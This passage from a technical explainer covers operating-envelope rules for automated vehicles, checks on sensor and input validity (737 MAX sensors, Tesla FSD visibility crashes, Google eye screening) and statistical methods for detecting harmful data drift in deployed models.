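Existing rules give the idea some support but differ on the details. Germany's new regulation on remote driving requires a defined operating domain, including network coverage, and a function for the minimal risk manoeuvre, but doesn't specify how to design that function. A British standard, BSI Flex 1886, calls for enough onboard self-driving ability to carry out the manoeuvre when the link fails. A separate fallback system, however, conflicts with ISO 23793-1, which places the manoeuvre inside the automated driving system. A shared system is cheaper, but whatever has put it outside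 its operational design domain may also stop the fallback from working.

### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Countries voted twice on identical rules because two overlapping groups of countries belong to separate treaties, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains. Under the older, 1958 treaty, autonomous vehicles produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks.

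As of early December 2026, that version is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft, which is to become Regulation No. 185, to the member countries on 30 July. It counts as adopted six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. The United States, Canada and China are outside the 1958 treaty and took part in the other vote, under a 1998 treaty. Under the 1998 treaty, each country decides whether to put the rules into national law, and one that cannot do so explains why in writing, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

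The draft of January 2026 required manufacturers to describe the ODD's geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and other road users. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the draft set no numerical performance requirements. Instead, a manufacturer submits a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable, and then monitors its vehicles in use. Japan's representative likewise said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass or fail tests, according to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026).

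One company could choose a rain limit of 5 mm per hour and another 20 mm per hour, and both could win approval. This is reasonable because their sensors differ. But the quality of an envelope then depends heavily on how closely the authority examines the company's argument for it.

Under draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, a manufacturer might not have to change the ODD when it expands to a new area if conditions there fall within the existing limits. But it has to amend the safety case if the traffic laws or local driving habits differ from those the system has shown it can follow. A robotaxi approved for rain of up to 5 mm could therefore start operating in a second city with the same climate, but it would need new evidence if drivers there treat a flashing light differently.

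### Waymo's flooded road

A company can also narrow an envelope after its vehicles are on the road. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. It drove into the flood, but nobody was hurt (Transport Topics, *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident*, 2026). Waymo suspended its service in the city.

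The same day, Waymo narrowed the approved conditions for all 3,791 affected vehicles. It used weather-related controls and map changes to stop them from driving at times and in places with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later, and the company filed the recall report on 6 May. No car had to visit a garage, because Waymo owns the fleet and had already applied the interim remedy to all of it while it developed a final one.

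The car detected the water, but its response was at fault because it could still drive slowly into water that might be too deep, and slowing down doesn't help once a car starts to float. The interim remedy kept vehicles away from places where this could happen but didn't correct the response. In the terms of the sample specification, Waymo excluded something like the combination of flood-prone road and heavy rain. The company can check for that combination with a forecast and a map before the car sets off, whereas the car sees the water only when it gets there.

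Such a rule excludes a lot of safe driving. If a storm threatens 100 flood-prone stretches of road and floods three, closing all 100 rules out 97 that were passable. That seems justified as long as a mistake can mean losing control of the vehicle. The rule also misses some floods. A burst water main can flood a road on a dry day, and if nobody has marked that road as risky, the car's own response is the only protection. The final remedy therefore has to change that response.

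### Conditions that nobody listed or the vehicle cannot observe

The sample specification limits rain but does not mention standing water, a gap that the San Antonio flood makes obvious. Once the rain eases, the specification allows the system to operate on a road under half a metre of water. This follows from what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, that a system may operate at every value of an attribute its specification does not mention.

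The opposite default is to forbid whatever the specification does not mention. This works for attributes on a standard list. Engineers can go through ISO 34503 line by line, and if the specification does not cover snow, the vehicle does not drive in snow. It cannot work for a condition missing from both the specification and the list, because no sensor or test covers it. Lists also differ. Shakeri notes that some standards might include the type of asphalt while others leave it out as too detailed. Streets change too, so a list that was complete before rental scooters arrived may now be incomplete. For such gaps, a company has to rely on broader warning signs, such as a rise in hard braking, and add the missing condition once it understands the cause.

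Listing a condition does not help if the vehicle cannot observe it. Shakeri's example is smoke, which a car may have no detector for. If the envelope forbids smoke, that car cannot determine whether it meets the restriction. Its designers could treat "unknown" as forbidden, in which case it never drives, or as allowed, in which case the restriction has no effect. More usefully, they could get the information elsewhere, for instance from fire service alerts. Another car might have sensors that work well in smoke, so its designers could safely omit any mention of smoke. Because a condition can be missing either because it is harmless or because everyone forgot it, an envelope should record which attributes its writers left out on purpose, and why.

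Even a condition that the vehicle does measure needs a margin for error. If the robotaxi's rain sensor can read up to 20% low, the true rate may be 5.6 mm per hour when the sensor reads 4.5. To stay within the true limit of 5, the vehicle has to treat any reading above 4 as outside its envelope. It will then sometimes stop in rain it could have handled.

Grip is harder still, because a vehicle measures how slippery a surface is mainly by braking on it. The warehouse robot could brake lightly at the start of each aisle and lower its top speed if the wheels slip. This would add a second or two to each trip and detect a floor that is wet all over, but not a puddle halfway down the aisle.

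## Checking whether each input can be trusted

A rain limit in an operating envelope protects a robotaxi only if the rain sensor works. A leaf stuck to the sensor can make it read 0 mm per hour in a downpour, and the vehicle then passes its envelope check. A system should therefore check a reading before using it to decide what it may do. Engineers mostly use four methods, each of which misses some kinds of degraded input: range and completeness checks, sensor self-tests, comparison between sensors, and scores for image quality.

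### Range checks, completeness checks and self-tests

A range check tests whether a single value falls between the lowest and highest values that could be real. Suppose a hospital's software accepts blood potassium readings from 1 to 10 millimoles per litre. If a nurse means to type 4.1, the check will catch 41 but miss 5.1, because many patients do have a potassium level of 5.1. Narrower limits would catch more typing errors but would also reject true readings from some of the sickest patients, whose values are furthest from normal.

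A system can also check how readings change over time. A thermometer in a cold store that jumps from 4 to 30 °C within a second has probably failed, although both temperatures are possible. One that reads exactly 4.00 °C all day is also suspicious, since real temperatures fluctuate. But a thermometer whose error grows by a tenth of a degree each week passes all of these tests for months.

A completeness check identifies which of a model's expected inputs are missing or out of date. The blood-count rule for Epic's new sepsis score is one example. The check has to run before missing values are filled in, because some software replaces a missing laboratory value with the average for all patients. The record then looks complete, and the patient may look healthier than they are. A completeness check also can't detect a value that belongs to the wrong patient.

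In a self-test, a sensor or its attached electronics checks its own circuit and marks the reading as valid or invalid. This catches faults such as a broken wire, but not a sensor that works electrically and measures the wrong thing, so it would probably miss the leaf on the rain sensor.

### Comparing two sensors on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its fuselage to measure the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If a sensor's electrical circuit breaks or shorts, the unit that receives its signal stops marking the angle as valid. But a bird strike can bend the sensor's vane without damaging the circuit, and the flight computers then receive a wrong angle marked as valid.

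Sensor failures of this second kind occurred in both 737 MAX crashes, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), in which the US aviation regulator set out the required repairs. The crashes, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killed 346 people. Before the first crash, a repair had left a replacement sensor miscalibrated, and nobody noticed.

The wrong angle went to a function called MCAS, ordinary software with no AI. Boeing added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines made the control column feel lighter in some manoeuvres than regulations allow. When the angle of attack rose too high in manual flight, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing on the tail, to push the nose down. A single sensor could trigger it. If that sensor kept reporting a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after the pilots had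 corrected it with their trim switches and released them. A range check would have helped little, because Boeing built MCAS to act on unusually high angles.

If the two sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the corrected software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light. Mechanics must then repair the fault before the aircraft flies again. The FAA's *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains that Boeing based the limit on the sensors' tolerances and on normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. A much lower limit would disable MCAS on healthy aircraft, and a much higher one could let a faulty sensor trigger it.

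Two sensors can show that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. A third would usually make that clear. With readings of 4, 5 and 24, for example, the software could discard the 24 and carry on. Many commenters on the draft directive asked for a third sensor, including the British Airline Pilots Association and families of people killed in Ethiopia. The FAA declined because the aircraft can fly and land safely without MCAS, and its rules require a function to survive a single failure only if safe flight depends on it. That reasoning works for MCAS but not for functions a machine cannot do without. A robotaxi that can no longer rely on its cameras at 60 km/h, for instance, still needs some view of the road to stop.

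Comparison fails when both sensors are wrong in the same way, because they agree. It also lets through errors smaller than the limit. According to the FAA, the software reduces the effect of these smaller errors by using the median of the two current readings and the value it used last time. If it last used 3 degrees and the sensors now read 3 and 7, the median is 3. If the faulty sensor then swings to −1, the median is still 3. A sensor that swings back and forth has little influence, but a constant error of 5 degrees can still shift the result. The FAA tested the aircraft with constant errors of up to 5.5 degrees and found it safe.

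When the self-test finds a fault in one sensor, MCAS keeps running on the other, with nothing to compare it against. The FAA accepts this because a second, undetected failure on the same flight is extremely improbable, and because MCAS now acts only once each time the angle rises too high, which pilots can counter with the control column alone. This limit is as important as comparing the sensors, since it still works if every check on the input has failed.

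A check is useless if its result doesn't reach anyone. The 737 MAX has a cockpit message that appears when the readings from its two angle-of-attack sensors differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Boeing meant the message to be standard but mistakenly linked it to an optional gauge, so it did not work on aircraft without the gauge.

Comparison can raise false alarms too. In the new design, the two flight computers also check each other's commands to the stabilizer. During test flights, a warning light came on because the computers were using different input data, and Boeing had to revise the software.

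### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Comparing sensors works best when they fail for different reasons. Fog hides a car from a camera much more than from a radar, so if only the radar detects a car ahead, the system has reason to distrust the camera. Two cameras facing a low sun, however, may both miss the same truck. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system now relies on cameras alone, and a human driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over.

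The system can still assess the images themselves. An image-quality score measures properties such as sharpness or contrast. A simple version measures how abruptly brightness changes by adding up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. For example, a row of four pixels across the edge of a dark car might have brightness values of 20, 20, 200 and 200. The differences are 0, 180 and 0, so the score is 32,400. If blur changes the values to 20, 80, 140 and 200, each difference is 60 and the score drops to 10,800. The system treats the image as degraded if the score falls below a threshold.

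Such a score is a poor guide to whether the important part of the image is visible. A perfect photograph of a blank wall scores close to zero because it contains no edges. An image can also score high when glare hides a pedestrian in one corner, because the rest of the street is sharp. Developers can instead train a classifier on images that people have labelled as usable or unusable, but it may miss conditions that were rare in its training data. The images from the newer mammography scanner, which made Google's system recall far more women, would probably have passed either check.

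When Tesla moved away from radar, it introduced a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. In 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE24031 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*), into four crashes with FSD engaged in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, the car killed a pedestrian.

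By March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death. NHTSA then upgraded the case to a fuller engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes of the same type, in which FSD had either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

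Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. Tesla's analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, which does not mean it would have prevented them. Tesla did not expect it to make any difference in the other six. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and its concerns extend to the updated version. NHTSA was also looking at six more recent incidents that may be related.

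NHTSA cannot estimate how often the system fails to detect poor visibility from nine crashes alone. It would need to know how many times cars met fog or glare and how many of those times the system noticed. There may also have been more than nine crashes, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying them all consistently.

Some of the missing figures are among those that NHTSA demanded from Tesla on 2 July 2026, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01*. For each kind of poor visibility that makes FSD hand control back to the driver, the regulator asks for these intervals:

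- from when the obscurity first comes into view to when the system recognizes it
- from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage
- from first detection to any alert
- from the alert to disengagement

These times matter because a correct warning can still come too late. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second) and does not slow down by itself. If the system takes three seconds to recognize a fog bank and one more to sound an alert, and the driver takes two seconds to react, the car covers 167 metres before the driver brakes. Cutting the recognition time to one second would shorten that distance by 56 metres.

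NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognize at all and requests everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". It asks about a 2024 change in which Tesla turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. That change would not affect detection, but it could make the warning easier for a driver to miss.

Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026, and NHTSA had announced no outcome by early December. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), an October review of the investigations into Tesla, lists no step in this one after March.

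### Google's eye screening in Thailand

A system can also be too strict about its inputs. Google built a system to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from photographs of the eye. In 2020, Beede and colleagues at Google Health published a study of its use in Thai clinics, where it rejected many photographs that were still usable. *AI in the "Real World"* (2020) attributes the rejections to the algorithm's training on high-quality images of patients in the United States and India, which left it unable to handle the lower-quality images that the clinics produced.

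When the system refuses a poor photograph, it avoids making a diagnosis that might be wrong. But the patient leaves without a result, and the clinic has to take another picture or send the patient to a specialist.

Rejecting a poor photograph can do more harm than reading it less accurately, as an invented example shows. Suppose the system rejects the photographs of 200 patients, 16 of whom have the disease. The clinic refers all 200 to a hospital, but only half go after hearing that their photograph was unclear, so eight of the 16 ill patients are seen. Now suppose the system had read the photographs anyway and found 12 of the 16. If nine in ten patients go to the hospital when told they have signs of disease, about 11 of the ill patients are seen. Far fewer healthy people would make the trip, unless the system raised a great many false alarms.

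The result depends on the assumptions. If the system could find only six of the 16 in poor photographs, rejecting those photographs would be better, particularly if the other ten patients went home believing they were healthy. To know whether the check protects patients or just turns them away, a developer needs to measure the system's accuracy on the photographs that the check rejects, which means having specialists grade some of them.

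In its account of the study, *AI in the "Real World"* attributes the oversights to a poor understanding of how the clinics already screened patients, and argues that Google could have prevented them by involving nurses and patients before deployment. Nurses and patients could certainly have shown the developers what ordinary photographs looked like, but someone would still have had to retrain the model, relax the check or improve the photography.

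### Choosing the threshold

Tesla's system missed degraded images and Google's rejected usable ones. For a given check, reducing one of these errors usually increases the other. Suppose a check scores 1,000 images from 0 to 1, and 50 of them are truly unusable:

| Reject images scoring below | Unusable images accepted (of 50) | Usable images rejected (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 60 |
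| 0.7 | 2 | 240 |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 rejects ten more unusable images but also 50 more usable ones, or five usable images for each unusable one. Raising it to 0.7 rejects only eight more unusable images and another 180 usable ones, or about 22 for each. Of the three thresholds, 0.5 is best if accepting an unusable image is ten times as bad as rejecting a usable one, and 0.7 is best if it is 30 times as bad.

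The same reasoning gives a rule for a single image. Let p be the probability that the image is unusable, M the harm of accepting an unusable image, and R the harm of rejecting a usable one. Rejecting does less expected harm when pM is greater than (1 − p)R, which means when

p > R / (R + M)

If M is ten times R, the system should reject any image with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being unusable. If M is 30 times R, the limit falls to 1 in 31. A driving system in fast traffic should therefore reject images more readily than an eye-screening system whose patients may not get a second chance to see a doctor.

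The best threshold also depends on how common degraded inputs are. If only five of the 1,000 images were unusable, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 would reject one more unusable image and about 52 more usable ones. With M ten times R, 0.3 would now be the best choice. Cars on a foggy coast may therefore need a stricter threshold than the same cars in a dry inland city.

False rejections also cause problems on the road. Drivers who get a visibility warning every clear morning will soon ignore it, and a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. NHTSA asks Tesla what it has done since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking related to visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real cases. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that, on the day it sent that request, the regulator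 closed a separate investigation into unexpected braking, citing the low demonstrated hazard to drivers. Unexpected braking can have many causes besides a mistaken visibility check, so this is only weak evidence that Tesla could safely use a stricter one.

A common way to cut false alarms is to wait until a problem persists, as the 737 MAX does when its sensors disagree. Suppose a camera check wrongly flags 1% of clear images, and the system reacts only after three flagged images in a row. If the errors were independent, a given run of three clear images would trigger a false alarm one time in a million. At ten images a second, waiting for the second and third images adds 0.2 seconds. But the errors are not independent, because whatever causes an error in one image is usually still there in the next, so waiting prevents fewer false alarms than this. Longer waits are risky at speed. A ten-second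 wait may be acceptable for a cockpit message, but a car at 100 km/h travels 278 metres in that time.

More information can reduce both errors at once. If one in five eye photographs fails because the patient blinked, a second attempt lowers the failure rate to about one in 25 without changing the threshold. But if the photographs fail because the room is too bright, a second attempt will probably be no better than the first, and the clinic needs to darken the room, for example with a window blind.

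## Detecting drift across many inputs

A quality check can catch a photograph that is too bright. But if a clinic starts to see much older patients, every photograph may pass the check, and only a comparison of many photographs will reveal the change. A drift monitor does this automatically by comparing a window of recent inputs, such as the last 200 X-rays, with reference data, usually the data used to approve the system.

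### Comparing one window with the reference data

The basic tool is a two-sample test, which measures how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, ran such tests on chest X-rays. They reduced each image to 64 numbers that summarize how the classifier represents it internally, then calculated a distance between 200 reference images and 200 new ones. Next they shuffled the 400 images into two random groups and recalculated the distance, 999 times over. If b of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

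p = (b + 1) / (999 + 1)

With b = 11, p is 0.012, so a difference this large would be rare if nothing had changed. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever p is 0.05 or less gives a false alarm in about 5% of windows.

Small windows can miss large changes. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Bavil and colleagues (2024) artificially raised the share of male patients in a dataset of 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario. With 500 images, the test's p-value never fell below 0.1. With 4,000 images, it fell below 0.05 only after a 40% increase, and a hospital that takes 100 X-rays a day needs 40 days to collect 4,000. The test also detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase in those aged 65 or over, and the researchers could not say why.

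One test is enough for a hospital that has just replaced a scanner and wants to know whether the new images differ. If the hospital repeats the test every day, false alarms accumulate. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, each day brings new images, and nothing changes. The probability of at least one false alarm in 60 days is then 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Over a year the hospital can expect about 18 false alarms, and a permission rule tied to the test would needlessly withdraw permitted actions about once every three weeks.

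Dividing the 5% among the year's 365 tests would correct for the repeated testing, but it lowers the threshold to about 0.00014. With 999 shuffles, p cannot be lower than 0.001, so the monitor would never raise an alarm. More shuffles would make alarms possible, but the images would still have to change much more to trigger one. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) reports the same two problems in simulations that rechecked a growing sample. An ordinary test soon exceeded its intended false-alarm rate of 10%, and correcting for the number of checks made it much less sensitive.

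### Accumulating evidence with a test martingale

Sequential methods avoid this by keeping a running total of the evidence, which anyone can check as often as they like. Suppose 30% of a hospital's patients were over 65 in the reference data, and the hospital wants to know if the share has risen to 45%. It starts with M = 1, then multiplies M by 0.45/0.30, or 1.5, for each new patient over 65 and by 0.55/0.70, or about 0.786, for each younger one.

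If the share is still 30%, the average factor is 0.30 × 1.5 + 0.70 × 0.786 = 1. M therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game: it goes up and down, but its expected next value always equals its current value. Statisticians call such a quantity a test martingale, provided that it starts at 1 and never becomes negative. It obeys a bound known as Ville's inequality:

P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α, if nothing has changed

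A fair gambling game shows why. If gamblers each start with €1 and quit on reaching €100, they cannot end up with more than €1 on average. If more than 1% of them reached €100, their winnings alone would push the average above €1. So for a false-alarm probability of at most 1%, the monitor raises an alarm at M = 100. This 1% limit covers the monitor's whole life, even if it checks M after every patient.

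If the share really has risen to 45%, M tends to grow. The average increase in ln M per patient is

0.45 × ln(1.5) + 0.55 × ln(0.786) ≈ 0.05

This is the information gained per observation, in units called nats. M has to grow from 1 to 100, so the delay is roughly

ln(100) / 0.05 = 4.6 / 0.05 ≈ 92 patients

Accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm would shorten the delay to about 60 patients. Small changes take far longer to detect. If the share had risen only to 33%, and the hospital had bet on exactly that share, each patient would provide about 0.002 nats of evidence and the delay would be about 2,200 patients.

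This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the bet matches the drift and that drift begins on the first day. If the hospital bets on 45% but the true share is 33%, ln M falls by about 0.03 per patient on average and M will probably never reach 100, so practical monitors spread their stake over several bets. Before drift begins, ln M falls by about 0.047 per patient on average, so after 1,000 ordinary patients M is so small that detecting the same rise to 45% would take about 1,040 patients instead of 92.

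The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure solves the second problem by starting a new bet at every observation and adding the results together, but this weakens its guarantee. It ensures that the average time to a false alarm is at least a chosen number of observations, but a false alarm should still be expected eventually. At 100 images a day, a setting of 20,000 means an average of at least 200 days before a false alarm.

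*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general bet that does not require guessing what will change. For each new case with a known correct answer, it calculates the share of reference cases on which the model's error was at least as large. If nothing has changed, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A run of values near 0 means the errors have become unusually large. One of the paper's bets multiplies M by 1.48 when the share is 0.02 and by 0.52 when it is 0.98.

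### Drift that does no harm

A monitor can correctly detect that the data have changed even though the system still works well. For example, if a hospital starts to see more young adults, whose risk of sepsis is low and easy to predict, a sepsis model may even become more accurate.

Prinster and colleagues tested a case like this with data from a US survey of medical spending. They changed the mix of people after the 500th of 3,000 cases without making the model's predictions less reliable. An ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway. WATCH did not, because it first gives more weight to the reference cases that resemble the new ones and then checks whether the errors still look unusual. When the researchers brightened photographs, WATCH raised no alarm for mild or moderate changes but did for the most severe. They later added a missing assumption to a theorem behind the method, which does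 not affect these experiments.

The Ontario X-rays show how hard it can be to tell whether drift is harmless. When Covid-19 arrived, a test that combined the images with the classifier's outputs detected the change after a delay, while the classifier's AUC hardly moved. But that AUC was an average over the 14 findings the classifier was built to predict. Covid-19 was not one of them, so the AUC did not measure how the classifier handled the new disease. Averages also hide problems with individual findings. When Kore and colleagues artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, the average scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for some findings moved more.

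Badea and colleagues separated drift from harm more cleanly by altering the classifier's internal numbers only in directions that its final layer ignores, so every output stayed the same. A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor of the outputs raised none. The researchers then applied 30 changes to the images, such as blur, noise and rotation, and ran the altered images through two classifiers. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%.

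Output measures better predicted how much the accuracy of the model's probabilities would suffer, but an internal measure better predicted the loss of AUC, so the results do not show that hospitals should monitor only outputs. The two classifiers were also weaker than the researchers had planned to accept, although two better ones gave the same result in the six trials with unchanged outputs. Badea and colleagues suggest matching the response to the alarm. A change in the internal numbers may justify looking for a cause, such as a new scanner setting, while a signal of harm may justify human review or a return to an earlier version of the model.

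### Tracking the error rate

The most direct way to find harmful drift is to monitor the errors themselves. This needs labels, meaning the correct answers for at least some cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas count drift as harmful when it raises the error rate by more than a chosen tolerance, ε. They calculate an upper bound U on the error rate in the reference data and a lower bound L on the average error rate since deployment. L remains valid however often they update it, and they can update it late if labels arrive late. The monitor raises an alarm when

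L > U + ε

For example, if a system got 5% of 1,000 test cases wrong, U might be 7.5%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the monitor would react only if L exceeded 12.5%. The true error rate could therefore more than double, from 5% to 12%, and the monitor would probably never react. More test cases would bring U closer to 5% but wouldn't change the tolerance, which is a decision about how much harm is acceptable.

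In one experiment, a network trained on clean handwritten digits received digits that were blurred, crossed by a zigzag line, or out of position. Only the change in position consistently raised the error rate enough for an alarm, although people would probably find those digits the easiest to read. With photographs in three levels of fog, only the thickest fog was consistently harmful. Someone looking at the inputs could easily have misjudged which changes were harmful.

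Averaging since deployment makes this monitor slow if drift starts late. Suppose the error rate is 5% for the first 1,000 cases and then jumps to 15%. The average passes 10% only after another 1,000 cases. In trials where the relation between inputs and correct answers changed, Prinster and colleagues compared WATCH with error tracking by this method, applied to how often the model's predicted range missed the true value. The average delays, in cases, were:

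| Data | WATCH, 1% false-alarm limit | Error tracking, 1% limit | WATCH, restarting | Error tracking, restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the strict limit, WATCH detected drift at least three times as fast as error tracking. Most of that difference disappeared when both methods periodically restarted their accumulation of evidence and were set to average 20,000 cases between false alarms, and error tracking was marginally faster on bicycle rentals. The choice of guarantee may matter more to a hospital than the choice of method.

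Either way, someone has to supply the labels. For the system whose error rate rose from 2% to 6%, each checked decision provides about 0.027 nats of evidence, so a martingale with a 1% false-alarm limit needs about 172 checks. That takes two days at 100 checks a day and more than two weeks at ten a day. A rise from 2% to 3% would take about 2,100 checks.

A second model can reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate an error rate. Suppose one language model answers 1,500 questions and another, acting as judge, marks 10% of the answers wrong. People check a separate 100 answers and find nine wrong, but the judge had marked only six of the 100 wrong. The judge seems to miss errors, so the corrected estimate is 10% + (9% − 6%) = 13%. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor, though a poor judge makes it less precise.

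Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, built a monitor on this idea and gave it one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. When they made a language model's questions harder, its average error passed the limit at step 280. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and a monitor that used only labelled cases raised one at about step 530. In an image test, the error passed the limit at step 600, and the same two monitors raised alarms at about steps 760 and 800, while a third that used no labels never raised one. The gain from adding unlabelled cases was modest, and the default setting allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a rule that withdraws permissions.

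### Estimating errors without labels

When inputs arrive without labels, a monitor has to estimate errors from the inputs alone. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the size of the main model's error on each case. They use labelled reference data to choose a cut-off so that most cases with predicted errors above it have large actual errors. In use, the monitor tracks the share of cases above the cut-off and raises an alarm when that share rises significantly.

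The second model can be inaccurate as long as it ranks most cases in roughly the right order. For example, if a lending model does badly on applicants under 25, the second model only has to learn that errors are more likely for young applicants. An influx of them then triggers the alarm before anyone knows who will repay.

The limit on false alarms holds only if cases that the second model flags but the main model handles well make up no larger a share of all cases than they did in the reference data. Nobody can check this without labels. The researchers do not claim that it always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic tests.

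The method detected 83% of harmful artificial shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The researchers also trained income predictors on 2014 census data from individual US states and ran each on data from other states and later years. On that data, the method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. An alarm from such a monitor therefore deserves attention, but the absence of one is weak evidence that no harmful shift has occurred. The second model can also be difficult to build. The one Badea and colleagues built for X-rays explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in errors, too little for a fair test of the method.

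Other label-free methods use different signals. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, look for disagreement between models and report few false alarms when a shift is harmless. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) also estimates how much performance would recover if each detected problem were fixed.

None of these methods can detect a change that affects only P(Y | X). When the committee in the first section lowered the cut-off for a disease, the model became less accurate, but the patients' blood values stayed the same. The model's outputs and any label-free estimate of its errors also stayed the same, because they depend only on the blood values. A label-free monitor with a 1% chance of giving a false alarm would therefore have only a 1% chance of catching this change.

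Assumptions can sometimes take the place of labels. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) assumes that a disease may become more or less common but that patients who have it look the same as before. Take the test from the first section that catches 90% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. If a share π of patients is ill, the share it flags is

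0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.1 + 0.8π

When π = 10%, the test flags 18% of patients. If that share falls to 11.6%, the formula gives π = 2%, so the hospital can infer, without diagnosing anyone, that the disease has become rarer.

But the same 11.6% could have another cause. The disease might be as common as ever while a new strain produces different symptoms, so that the test now catches only 26% of ill patients. The alarm rate would still be 0.26 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 11.6%, but the hospital would be missing about three quarters of its ill patients instead of having fewer of them. The number of alarms alone can't distinguish the two cases. More detailed data on symptoms might, and even a few dozen confirmed diagnoses would help a lot.

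### Monitoring closed commercial models

Hospitals buy many of their models from companies that do not reveal the models' training data or internal calculations. Stanford HAI notes that nearly all techniques for estimating a model's confidence need access to such information. A hospital can still record the model's inputs and outputs.

One simple tool is a control chart, which factories have long used to monitor production. The hospital calculates a daily average, such as the brightness of its images, and investigates when the average is more than three standard deviations from its usual level. If the daily averages follow a normal distribution, this gives a false alarm about once a year. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* applies control charts to incoming scans, in simulations with 100 images a day for 60 days. The method identified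 a switch from adults' to children's chest X-rays and a change in the source of the images. These are large changes, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method detects gradual ones.

Charting the outputs can detect drift very quickly. The software upgrade to a mammography system raised its recall rate from about 16% to 48%. A martingale that bet on such a rise would gain 0.28 nats per examination and raise an alarm after about 17 examinations, without any knowledge of how the system works. The alarm would not show whether the extra recalls were correct, but a jump that large is reason enough to check.

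A hospital can also compare the product with its own models. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five models to find bleeding in the brain and ran them alongside a commercial detector on 2,919 CT studies. The product was wrong in 454 of 1,302 cases (35%) when at least one of the five models disagreed with it, and in 138 of 1,617 (9%) when all five agreed. Disagreement is a useful warning, but all five models made the same mistake in almost a quarter of the cases the product got wrong. Most of these shared mistakes involved very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding.

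The value of a warning depends on how common bleeding is. Where 5% of scans show bleeding, flagging doubtful positive results improved their accuracy by 38% in relative terms, with false alarms in 0.14% of cases. Flagging doubtful negative results improved accuracy by just 0.4%, because the product's negative results were already about 98% accurate, and it caused false alarms in 1.4% of cases.

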